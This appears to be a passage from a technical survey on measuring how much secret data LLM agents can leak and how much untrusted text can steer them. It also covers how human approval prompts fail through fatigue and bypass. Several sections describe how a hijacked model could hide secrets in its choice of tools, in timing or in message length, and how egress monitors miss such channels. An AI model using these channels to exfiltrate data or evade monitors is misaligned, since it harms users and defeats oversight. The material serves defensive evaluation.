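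Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, gives the general argument for such a filter. He treats the model as an adversary and places fixed code between it and the tools. This code maps each proposed call to one of |D| declared capabilities or to a refusal. Processing an output further can't add information about the secret (the data-processing inequality). The filter's output therefore carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, whatever the model writes. The extra 1 is for the refusal, which an observer may also notice.

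Metere's figure covers only the choice of capability. With seven capabilities it gives 3 bits, but if one of them sends email and the body passes through unchanged, the call can leak as much as the body can hold. To apply the formula to a whole tool call, an evaluator must also count the permitted values of every argument.

Removing fields from an agent's input also limits leakage because, by the same inequality, the agent can't release more about a secret than it has received. If fixed code deletes all but the last four digits of the 16-digit number before the model reads it, even a 200-character message can reveal no more than 13.3 bits of the number. *L3M* bases its accounting on this limit, which becomes more useful when an agent sends many messages in one session.

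The guarantee depends on deleting the field before the model reads it. A filter that searches the finished message for the number could miss it, because the model may have reversed the digits or written them as words.

A field can also be made less precise instead of deleted. Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, calculate the effect for birth dates, assuming the year is already known and all days are equally likely. Releasing the full date leaks about 8.5 bits, releasing only the month and year leaks about 3.6, and releasing only the year leaks nothing.

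The remaining fields may still reveal the missing one. Clarkson and Schneider describe published data that lists a medical diagnosis and a favourite pet without names. If Alice is known to like cats and hardly anyone else does, a reader can pick out her row and learn her diagnosis. Removing a field therefore guarantees protection only for information that the remaining fields don't contain, and an evaluator has to consider what other knowledge an outsider could combine with those fields.

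An evaluator who knows the secret's distribution can set a second ceiling, because no release can leak more information than the secret contains. For the PIN, this ceiling is 13.3 bits, however long the message. If the evaluator also knows how an honest program behaves, they can calculate the actual leakage, as with Ana's reply to Dmitri. That calculation doesn't hold for a hijacked model, because the attacker chooses how the output depends on the secret.

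The distribution must also match what the attacker believes. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005), in *Belief in Information Flow*, describe an attacker who is almost sure that a password is A when it is really C. Learning that A is wrong changes this attacker's beliefs far more than learning that A is right would have. The factor of N from the capacity bound avoids this problem because it holds for every distribution.

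Measuring leakage is the most tempting alternative because it gives small numbers for ordinary text. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) estimates how many bits the visible output of seven language models carried about an attacker's target, such as a hidden system prompt. The estimates matched attack effort well when the attacker adapted each query to earlier replies. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the model's token scores, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

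These estimates help compare how much different outputs reveal, but they can't serve as a safety limit. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information with three methods and used the highest result. Each method gives a lower bound, so the true leakage may be higher than all three estimates. Leakage could also be higher with a different model or an attack outside the test set.

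*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing text and media for hidden data. Its developers consider a language model too opaque to analyse as a channel, so they test how much hidden data a set of adversarial encoders can get past the monitor. The result is similarly limited, because it applies to the encoders they tried and a hijacked model might use another.

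### Influence

The same method can measure how far untrusted data affects a trusted decision. Clarkson and Schneider define a quantity they call contamination, which corresponds to influence here. It is the information that a trusted output carries about untrusted inputs, for someone who already knows the trusted inputs:

influence = I(U; T_out | T_in)

U stands for the untrusted inputs, and T_in and T_out for the trusted inputs and outputs. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" gives the formula for Shannon leakage with public inputs. In the simplest example, a program compares one untrusted bit with one trusted bit and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one from the output, so the influence is 1 bit.

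For an agent under attack, the capacity is more useful than the average, because the attacker chooses the untrusted text. Clarkson and Schneider note that Newsome, McCamant and Song had already measured an attacker's influence as the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker can cause. If text in Ana's mailbox decides whether her agent adds a fixed meeting to the calendar, its influence is at most 1 bit. If an invoice decides which of eight saved payees receives a payment, its influence is at most 3 bits, and the money still goes to someone Ana knows. If the agent copies a 16-digit account number from the invoice, the influence is 53 bits, enough to send the money to any account.

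Under the FIDES policies, neither payment needs a prompt if the planning model never reads the invoice, but the influence differs by 50 bits.

Endorsements and approvals also differ in how much influence they allow. Suppose Ana approves every payment her agent proposes, but the software fixes the amount and allows only the eight saved payees. Including no payment, there are nine possible outcomes, so one approval lets through at most 3.2 bits of an attacker's influence. If she endorses a 2,000-character email instead, up to 13,140 bits of untrusted text can affect what the agent does next. The real limit may be lower because the agent's tools restrict its actions, but an evaluator would have to count those actions to find it.

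An answer can be wrong even if an attacker has little influence over it. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a separate measure, suppression, for the information lost about the correct output. If a quarantined model assigned severity levels to bug reports at random, an attacker would have no influence over the result, but the support team would learn nothing about the actual severity. Benchmarks capture at least part of this loss as failed tasks.

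### When one bit is a diagnosis

Counting bits measures how much information a release leaks, but not what that information means. One bit disclosing whether a patient has cancer can do more harm than a thousand bits of a weather report. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider (2014) add in *When Not All Bits Are Equal* that even the number of bits can depend on the format. By their estimate, a postal address takes 129 bits, while GPS coordinates for the same location take 69.

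Gain functions address part of the objection. For example, a patient record might contain a random 16-digit number and a diagnosis. The diagnosis is cancer with probability 1/2, heart disease with probability 1/4 or influenza with probability 1/4. One release reveals whether the diagnosis is cancer, and another reveals whether the number is even.

| Measure | Is it cancer? | Is the number even? |
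|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shannon leakage | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Min-entropy leakage, guessing the whole record | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Gain-function leakage, guessing only the diagnosis | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |

Capacity and Shannon leakage are the same for both answers, and min-entropy leakage is even higher for the harmless one. With a gain function that rewards only a correct diagnosis, the harmless answer has the lower leakage, as it should.

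But someone has to choose the gain function, and Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider say it is often hard to find one that captures enough without becoming too complicated. They also note that gain functions don't generalise Shannon entropy and don't suit an attacker who refuses to take any risk.

Another problem is that the logarithm measures a ratio, so the leakage does not depend on the scale of the gains. If every gain in the example were a thousand times larger, the leakage would still be 0.58 bits. Gain-function leakage can therefore show which release helps an attacker who wants the diagnosis, but not how much harm the disclosure does. Subtracting the expected gain before the release from the expected gain after it keeps the scale. If a correct guess would cost the patient $10,000, the release raises the expected harm by $2,500, from $5,000 to $7,500.

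Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider propose assigning a worth to each field of a record and to each combination of fields. A ten-digit PIN would then be worth more than a ten-digit phone number, and an address would be worth the same in either of two formats. Adding fields to a combination can never lower its worth. A combination can be worth more than its parts, as with an encrypted file and its key.

Fields that help to predict other fields should be assigned some of their worth. If postcode, birth date and gender together identify a person 60% of the time, their combined worth should be at least 60% of the worth of the person's identity. This deals with the problem of the favourite pet, but only if whoever assigns the worth knows about the connection. Listing all the fields and their connections in a mailbox full of free text would be a lot of work, and an attacker may know of connections that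 the evaluator doesn't.

The capacity bound applies regardless of what the secret is worth, because it limits the improvement for every non-negative gain function. But it doesn't protect a secret as small as a yes/no diagnosis, which a single bit can disclose completely. An evaluator should therefore compare the capacity with the size of the smallest fact that needs protecting, not the size of the whole record. If a one-bit answer could reveal that fact, shortening the answer won't help, so the software has to keep the fact, and anything that predicts it, away from the model that writes the answer.

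## Capping and adding up leakage over a whole session

An observer can combine everything an agent releases during a session, so limiting each release separately is not enough. Fixed code has to enforce those limits, and the evaluator has to add them up, along with whatever the agent's behaviour reveals between releases.

### Labels that carry a type

When the quarantined model in FIDES has to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, the software enforces the format with constrained decoding, which stops a language model from producing anything else. Costa and colleagues add the format to the label, next to confidentiality and integrity, and order the formats by how much information they can carry:

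bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A yes/no answer (bool) carries one bit, a choice from a list of three (enum) carries 1.58 bits, and free text (string) has no fixed limit. A policy can let an agent make a payment after reading a one-bit answer from an untrusted source, but not after reading free text from that source. It can apply the same distinction to answers about secrets. The AgentDojo runs of FIDES did not test such policies, because they did not use constrained output.

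The list of possible answers has to include failures, since an attacker may be able to cause one. *L3M* describes a program that uses a disposable model to check whether a web page reports a certain software fault. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and converts any other reply, and any crash or timeout, to "unclear". Each call then gives the page at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of influence over the main agent, provided the timing carries no further information.

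Typed labels limit the size of each answer but don't count the answers. Joining a label with itself gives the same label, so bool ⊔ bool = bool. If the planning model starts with an empty context and reads twenty yes/no answers, the type in its context label is still bool. A policy that accepts one-bit results would accept this context too, although the answers together can carry 20 bits. Limiting leakage over a whole session therefore requires a separate counter.

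### Charging for data when an agent reads it

*L3M* includes a design for such a counter, which its developers have not yet implemented. Each label K stands for a kind of information, such as payroll data. The software keeps two running totals for each kind: how many bytes of it the agent has read, and how many bytes the agent has sent out since it first read any. The design's central proposition is:

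leak(K) ≤ min(total bytes of K read, total bytes sent after reading K)

The first total limits the leak because an agent can't release more about a secret than it has taken in. The software has to count those bytes when the agent reads them, because once a model has processed the data, nobody can tell which parts of its output came from it. If an agent reads 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte requests, it can leak at most 64 bytes. Taking the minimum for each request separately and adding the results would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, which is needlessly high.

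The bound holds only if all data entering or leaving the agent passes through the meter. The software treats data from sources it doesn't recognise as non-public. It also marks each stored file with the amount of restricted information it may contain and ties that mark to the file's exact contents, so an agent can't hide data from the meter by saving it to disk for another agent to read.

The payroll total limits leaks of payroll data only if data under other labels doesn't reveal the same facts. If Ana's bank statements show her salary, her agent can leak it without opening the payroll file.

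Counting bytes gives a weak limit when an agent has to read long documents. For that case, *L3M* proposes splitting the work between two agents. Only the private agent can read the secrets, and only the public agent has network access. The public agent does the research and returns a menu of N options, and the private agent replies with the number of its choice. This reply carries at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for a menu of 256 options, however much the private agent has read.

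The public agent has to understand the options without help from the private one. If the options contain text derived from secrets, that text counts in full toward the leakage total. The log₂ N figure covers only the final choice. The private agent first has to send a request telling the public agent what to look for. If the private agent has already read the secrets, a 100-byte request can leak up to 800 bits, a hundred times as much as a choice from 256 options. Having the private agent write the request before it reads anything secret avoids this leakage.

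### A fixed list of tool calls

Metere limits what a model can do rather than what it can write. His filter maps each proposed call to a declared capability or a refusal, and it can be built into the runtime's code. The function that runs tool calls gets a *refinement type*, an ordinary type with a condition attached. Here, the condition is that the call's capability must be on the list declared for the current skill, a package of instructions and scripts that the agent has loaded. Before deployment, a type checker proves that this function can't run any other call, whatever the model writes. Someone still has to check that the rest of the runtime can't reach the tools another way.

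With |D| declared capabilities, each call has |D| + 1 possible outcomes, including refusal, so K calls have (|D| + 1)ᴷ possible sequences. Metere uses this number to show that a computer can search every sequence for rule violations. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. The choice of capabilities can therefore reveal at most 27.7 bits over the eight calls, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

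This limit doesn't cover the calls' arguments or the model's ordinary messages to the user. Metere's containment proof doesn't cover secrets in those messages either, and he relies on a separate scanner to catch them.

### Rules that judge meaning

Other systems decide what to release based on its meaning instead of its size. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that knows why its user is unavailable and has to help a coordinator find a meeting time. The application generates several candidate messages, from a full explanation to a single free slot. The software discards any that are insufficient for the task or break the rules, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated privacy risk. Each message carries conditions on who may receive it, for what purpose and for how long, and whether anyone may forward or store it.

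Xu and colleagues tested this with three small language models and 600 runs per policy. Five automated attackers tried to infer the private facts from the agents' internal messages, tool calls and stored notes. When agents shared everything, the best attacker was 32.6 percentage points more accurate than it would have been with only the final result. With the basic version of MNC, this fell to 3.5 points. In a test of the conditions on reuse, which kept the released text the same, attempts at forbidden forwarding, logging or storage succeeded 99.9% of the time when software controlled only the wording, and 0.4% of the time with MNC.

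Judging meaning catches leaks that a search for forbidden words misses. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether the recipient of an agent's reply can infer sensitive facts about the user from indirect cues. It compares each case with a control in which the agent has no sensitive facts to reveal. Inference exposed far more than direct disclosure did. Instructing the model to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leak, but recipients could still infer some sensitive facts.

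But MNC's risk score is an estimate and doesn't give a limit in bits. Xu and colleagues restrict their privacy claims to the attackers they tested, and a better attacker might learn more. An evaluator could add a limit by fixing the wording of every candidate in advance, since a choice among 40 fixed messages carries at most 5.3 bits. MNC's application can also write candidates from private data, in which case the text of the message can leak information too.

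### Why capacities add

Suppose Dmitri gets two answers from Ana's agent, the first with N₁ possible values and the second with N₂. He can choose his second question after seeing the first answer, but each first answer still leads to at most N₂ second answers. There are therefore at most N₁ × N₂ possible transcripts. The same reasoning applies to n answers, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

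session capacity ≤ log₂(N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ Nₙ

If the number of possible answers depends on what came before, each N must be the largest number possible at that step. The bound also holds when a model phrases its answers at random.

Twenty yes/no answers can form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different transcripts, so their capacity is 20 bits. If Ana's salary is a whole number of dollars below $1,048,576, Dmitri can ask whether it is at least $524,288 and then keep halving the range. After twenty answers he knows the exact salary, even though each answer on its own satisfies a one-bit policy. He could also ask for the salary's twenty binary digits in a fixed order, so adapting the questions to earlier answers doesn't raise the limit.

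The number of answers can also carry information. If the agent may stop at any point and Dmitri can tell when it has stopped, there are 2²¹ − 1 possible transcripts, including the empty one, so the capacity is almost 21 bits.

The sum can overstate the leak, since asking the same question twice reveals nothing new. It also stops being useful once it reaches the size of the secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that combines a local model, which can read the user's private documents, with a cloud model that can't. A ledger limits how much private information each answer may use, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The researchers hid a code with a million possible values in the documents and asked 48 questions meant to extract it. The answers revealed the code 46 times without a budget and never with a budget of 16 nats.

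The researchers call the second result an observation rather than a guarantee, because a code with a million possible values contains only 13.8 nats of information. Even a budget of 4 nats gave only a weak bound of 0.34 on the probability of a leak. The budget probably limits average information, which allows rare but complete disclosures. A min-capacity of 4 nats would limit the chance of guessing the code to about 55 in a million. The median answer used 10 nats, so two such answers could together exceed the code's 13.8 nats.

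### Tracking what an observer could know

Adding capacities limits the average improvement in an observer's guesses, but one unlucky combination of answers can still reveal everything. The system in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) instead works out what the observer would know after each possible answer. It keeps an estimate of the observer's beliefs as a probability distribution and refuses any question whose answer could raise the probability of a secret value above a set threshold.

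Deciding when to refuse a question is hard because whether the answer reveals too much can depend on what the answer is. Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues give an example in *Knowledge inference for optimizing and enforcing secure computations*. The secret is a number from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and no value's probability may rise above 1/5. Someone asks whether the number is at least 7. A "no" leaves seven possible values, each with probability 1/7, which is acceptable, but a "yes" leaves three, each with probability 1/3, which is too high.

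The system must refuse the question whatever the number is, even if the number is 3 and answering "no" seems safe. If it refused only when the true answer was "yes", a refusal would reveal that the number is 7, 8 or 9. When the system always refuses, an observer who knows the threshold can predict the refusal and learns nothing from it.

*Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to the set of secrets that are still possible. In its example, a user is at (300, 200) on a map, and an app asks whether the user is within 100 units of various places, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. The policy requires more than 100 locations to remain possible after either answer.

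| Question | Response | Locations still possible by Anosy's count | Exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (200, 200)? | yes | 6,837 | 20,201 |
| Near (300, 200)? | yes | 2,537 | 5,101 |
| Near (400, 200)? | refused | 0 if the answer were yes | 1 if the answer were yes |

Anosy's counts are lower because it approximates each region with a rectangle that fits inside it. It may therefore refuse too early, but never too late. In the researchers' tests, a more precise version that combines several rectangles allowed up to 14 questions before a refusal, compared with 7 for single rectangles.

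In this example, "yes" answers to the first and third questions would reveal the user's exact location. That is 17.3 bits of information on a map of 401 by 401 points, although the two answers have a combined capacity of only 2 bits. The capacity bound is still correct because it averages over all users, and very few of them are at that point. For a user who is there, tracking what the observer could know gives much better protection.

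Such tracking works only for narrow questions. Anosy handles yes/no questions about whole numbers and rejects any question it hasn't analysed in advance. Keeping a probability distribution takes a lot of computation. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) found that simpler shapes made this much faster, with little or no loss of precision in its tests. Neither method could follow everything an email might imply. An evaluator could track knowledge for structured facts such as a location or a calendar, and add up capacities for the rest.

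### When a budget runs out

Anosy returns an error when a question would break the policy, which usually makes an agent's task fail. *L3M* separates counting from enforcement. The totals only grow, and a separate limit determines when the agent is stopped.

One version of MNC keeps a cumulative risk budget. If no message fits the remaining budget, the software can pass the private computation to a trusted service, withhold the message or ask the user. Xu and colleagues measured how the budget's size affected the results. The attacker's advantage in the table is how much more accurate the best of their attackers was with the internal data than with only the final result.

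| Risk budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's advantage (points) | Passed to trusted service | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 | 13.2% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 3.8% | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased task completion by 14.6 points and quadrupled the attacker's advantage. Raising it further increased the attacker's advantage but not task completion. The table doesn't show how many approval prompts each budget would cause.

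Anyone measuring an agent with a leakage budget should include those requests in the HITL load. If Ana approves a message that goes over the budget, the evaluator still has to add its capacity to the total, because Dmitri remembers what he has already learned. He also remembers it in later sessions, so a budget that resets every morning would let him spread his twenty questions over twenty days. The total should cover all recipients together unless the evaluator has a reason to believe that they won't compare answers. *L3M*'s totals do this within each agent, because they count by kind of information and not by recipient.

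### What the sequence of tool calls reveals

Even if an evaluator counts every message, an observer may learn something from what the agent does. FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which Costa and colleagues define by treating each sequence of steps as a function g that changes the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states that look identical to the observer and differ only in their secrets, written d₁ =ᴸ d₂. Explicit secrecy requires that:

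if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

Because the same g appears on both sides, the definition compares what one sequence of steps would do with different secrets. It doesn't cover the possibility that a different secret would have led the agent to take different steps.

Suppose Ana's agent reads her private calendar and then calls one of two public tools, which list today's trains and today's flights. Neither call has arguments, so no secret data goes out, and either sequence satisfies explicit secrecy. But someone who can see the calls learns how she is likely to travel. If both calls pass their policy checks, Ana doesn't get a prompt.

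An evaluator can limit this leak by counting sequences. If the agent takes ten steps and chooses among twelve tools at each one, there are 12¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 62 billion:

10 × log₂ 12 = 35.8 bits

If the agent can also stop early, the total rises to 36.0 bits. That is more than enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, and it would raise the chance of guessing a random 16-digit number from 1 in 10¹⁶ to about 1 in 150,000. These figures assume the worst case, where an attacker controls the planning model and uses the tools as a code. An honest agent doing ordinary work would probably reveal much less.

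The count covers only which tools the agent calls. If a tool accepts public arguments that the agent can vary, each combination of arguments counts as a separate tool. For example, a weather tool that works for 50 cities adds 50 options instead of one.

The limit is lower if the observer can't see every call. Suppose the observer sees calls to only three of the twelve tools and can't tell when the agent uses the others. The observer then sees a sequence of at most ten calls. There are 88,573 such sequences, so they carry at most 16.4 bits. The leak disappears if the planning model fixes the whole sequence before it reads any secrets and the plan contains no branches. Hiding secrets in variables can have the same effect, though FIDES didn't hide trusted secrets in its AgentDojo runs.

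### The person's answers and the timing

A person's decision to approve or refuse a message can also leak information. If Dmitri knows that Ana's agent has proposed sending him a message, he learns one bit from whether it arrives. Anosy can avoid leaks through refusals by making its decisions independent of the real secret. Ana can't do this, because she reads the actual message and may refuse it for what it says. Her decision may also depend on things her agent has never read. An evaluator should therefore add one bit for each approval prompt whose outcome an observer can see.

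Timing can carry more information than both the answers and the choice of tools. If each of ten calls can go out in any minute of its own one-hour period, the times carry up to 10 × log₂ 60, or 59.1 bits. Software can remove this leak by sending messages at fixed times, whether or not the agent finished early. If it doesn't restrict the times, the limit on leakage depends on how precisely the observer can measure them, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

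Message length can also leak information. A count of possible messages already accounts for their lengths, but if encryption hides the text, an observer can still see how long each message is. *L3M*'s bound for its private and public agents therefore assumes that the private agent's messages total a fixed k bytes, including padding. Under that condition, and if the two agents have no other way to communicate, the public agent's total output can reveal at most 8k bits about the private data.

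### A session total

The leakage limit for a session is the sum of the limits on its parts. Suppose Ana approves three releases: a yes/no answer, one of eight options, and one of 40 fixed messages. Her agent takes up to ten steps with twelve tools, and an observer can see every call and the outcome of each prompt.

| Source of leakage | Limit | Ana's session | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the releases | sum of log₂ N | 1 + 3 + 5.3 = 9.3 bits | Fixed code rejects every other output |
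| Choice and order of tools | log₂ of the number of visible sequences | 36.0 bits | The count includes arguments that can vary |
| Answers to prompts | 1 bit per prompt | 3 bits | Each answer is a simple yes or no |
| Timing | log₂ of the number of possible times, for each call | 0 bits | Calls go out at fixed times |
| Total | sum of the above | 48.3 bits | |

Only 9.3 of the 48.3 bits are in content that Ana reviewed. Most of the rest comes from the choice of tools, which no approval prompt covers. The parts overlap, because sending a message is also a tool call and a refusal may change the visible sequence. Their sum can therefore overstate the leak but can't understate it. Allowing the calls to go out at any minute of the hour would raise the total to 107.4 bits.

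Influence adds up in the same way. If the planning model reads twenty yes/no answers about untrusted emails, the senders together have up to 20 bits of influence over what it does next. Twenty answers would probably be no better than one for injecting an instruction, but they could select one of about a million plans if the agent's behaviour depended on every answer.

Some leaks have no limit that an evaluator can calculate, and the evaluation should list them as unmeasured instead of counting them as zero:

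- the timing of calls, if the software doesn't send them on a fixed schedule
- the size of network packets, if the software doesn't pad them
- side effects of tools, such as a website's visitor statistics
- anything the user copies from the agent's answer and sends to someone else
- releases from earlier sessions that nobody recorded

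## Correcting the count for approvers who make mistakes

Published prompt counts are based on an ideal approver who allows every legitimate request and refuses every harmful one. With such an approver, an extra prompt takes time but can only make an agent safer. Real approvers sometimes refuse legitimate requests and allow harmful ones, and they probably make more of these mistakes as the number of prompts grows. An evaluator can correct for this by reporting an error rate alongside the count.

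### The error term

A harmful action can go ahead in two ways: the policy allows it without asking anyone, or a person gets a prompt and wrongly approves it. Let u be the share of harmful effects that the policy allows without asking, and let m(n) be the chance that a person who has already answered n prompts wrongly approves a harmful one. Then:

residual attack success = u + (1 − u) × m(n)

Suppose Ana's agent asks her about three quarters of the harmful actions an attacker could cause, so u is 0.25. If she approves half of the harmful requests she sees, the residual attack success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. With a perfect approver, m(n) is zero and the residual attack success equals u, so asking about more actions always reduces it. If m(n) rises with n, asking about more actions lowers u but raises m(n), so the residual attack success can rise or fall.

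The formula covers only attacks in which the agent attempts something harmful. If the model resists some injected instructions, the evaluator has to multiply the result by the share of attacks that lead to such an attempt. The formula also assumes one approval prompt per attack, but an attack that causes several gives the approver more chances to make a mistake.

### One prompt in 750

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) replayed the correct tool calls for all 97 AgentDojo tasks through software that asks for approval of consequential calls. The software produced an average of 0.75 prompts per benign task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across suites. This average is close to the 0.74 prompts per completed task that Basic, the plain agent without labels, needed with GPT-5.

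Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and the attack causes one prompt. Over 1,000 tasks, a person answers about 750 routine prompts and one caused by the attack. The attack rate is only an illustration, but even at one attack in 100 tasks, about 75 of every 76 prompts would be routine.

At Prudentia's lower rate of 0.09 prompts per completed task, about one prompt in 90 would matter. This is an advantage only if the harmful action still causes a prompt. A policy that prompts less often because it lets more harmful actions through only moves those actions from m(n) to u.

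Because of this ratio, the overall approval rate is a poor measure of attention. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of these prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Measuring m requires requests that the evaluator knows are harmful.

### Errors with four displays

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the error rate depends on what the prompt shows. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four displays. Every participant made 12 decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about benign ones. In a typical unsafe case, the agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient. The request looks harmless on its own, but the agent has built the file from data that the user said must not leave.

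| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

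Each percentage covers 120 decisions. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two displays contain the same facts, and after adjustment the last one did better by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Rearranging the facts may therefore have had no effect. The 30.8-point gap between the first and last displays is more convincing. Its range would be about 19 to 43 points if every decision were independent, but the true range is wider because each participant made six of the decisions.

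Better displays also made people refuse more legitimate work. Between the last two, the adjusted change in benign approvals was a drop of 1.7 points, with an interval from a drop of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5, so the study can't rule out a substantial cost. Applying its rates to the earlier example shows how much the base rate matters:

| Over 1,000 tasks with one attack | Short description | Best display |
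|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the attack | 45% | 76% |
| Benign requests refused, out of 750 | about 63 | about 106 |
| Time spent deciding | 3.4 hours | 6.9 hours |

At these rates, stopping each additional attack would mean refusing about 140 more legitimate requests. Real users would probably refuse far fewer legitimate requests but also miss more attacks, because they would not expect half of the requests to be unsafe.

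The best display needs software that tracks which data went into each file. That software flagged 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, but the participants always saw correct information. Label-based agents already track much of this data, so with little extra overhead their prompts could show why a call failed its check.

### After fifty prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, under conditions closer to ordinary work. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew the session was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through, the research company running the test changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

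The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%, so m was 86.4%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so m(n) rose from about 0.83 to 0.95.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, so some might read more carefully at home. People who approve without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may come from their making up more of the group that got that far. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the contrast with Hossain and colleagues' 24% to 55% fits the idea that people look less closely when bad requests are rare.

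With these rates, asking less often can be safer even when it leaves many harmful actions unchecked. Suppose one policy asks about everything, and its users have passed 50 prompts. Its residual attack success is 0.95. A second policy asks so seldom that its users stay at the early rate of 0.83. The two are equally safe when:

u + (1 − u) × 0.83 = 0.95, which gives u ≈ 0.71

The second policy could let 70% of harmful actions through without an approval prompt and still do slightly better than the first, which mainly shows how little protection either policy gives.

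A person reaches 50 prompts after about 67 tasks at 0.75 prompts per task, and after about 550 tasks at Prudentia's rate. Whether that difference helps depends on how much the person's attention recovers between sessions, which the test did not measure.

### A simulation of asking less

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off over sessions of ten AgentDojo tasks, with an approver who becomes more likely to approve after each prompt. They had no human participants and chose the fatigue parameters themselves. The table gives the results for their central setting, and its last two columns are estimates derived from those results.

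| Policy | Attack success | Implied u | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about nothing | 0.62 | 1 | – |
| Ask about everything | 0.35 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Ask only about amounts and new payees | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The estimates assume that 0.62 is the share of attacks that succeed when nobody checks, and that every harmful action causes a prompt when the agent asks about everything. Under the selective policy, actions that never caused a prompt accounted for 0.25 of the 0.31, so u is 0.25/0.62, or 0.40. The other 0.37 (0.62 − 0.25) did cause prompts, and people wrongly approved 0.06, so m is 0.06/0.37, or 0.16.

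The selective policy did slightly better overall, but most of its remaining failures were in actions it never asked about. Improving the display or reducing fatigue further could remove at most 0.06. Which policy does best also depends on the fatigue parameters, so the simulation doesn't establish that selective asking is safer, though it does show why an evaluator should report u and m separately.

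### When people stop reading or switch prompts off

Makers of coding agents can see how often users approve real prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and by August 2026 it was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan covers a whole piece of work and arrives once, which may be why people examine it more closely.

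Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

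Users seem to approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving actions in advance, and a prompt count would miss that supervision.

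Skipping prompts raises u because harmful actions no longer reach a person. If attacks were spread evenly over sessions, starting a quarter of the sessions without checks would make u at least 0.25 for Claude Code's users as a group. If approvers in the other sessions made errors at the testers' rate, the share of attacks that succeed would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864, or about 90%, before counting the model's own resistance and any other safeguards.

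In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, collected between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which corresponds to u. In 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the effect, which corresponds to m. A few reports involved both. People choose which problems to report, so these figures are not accident rates. They do suggest that counting prompts misses a common failure, because users who are prompted hundreds of times per session can end up turning the prompts off.

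Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, but it gives little reason to expect that experts or better-informed users would bring m close to zero.

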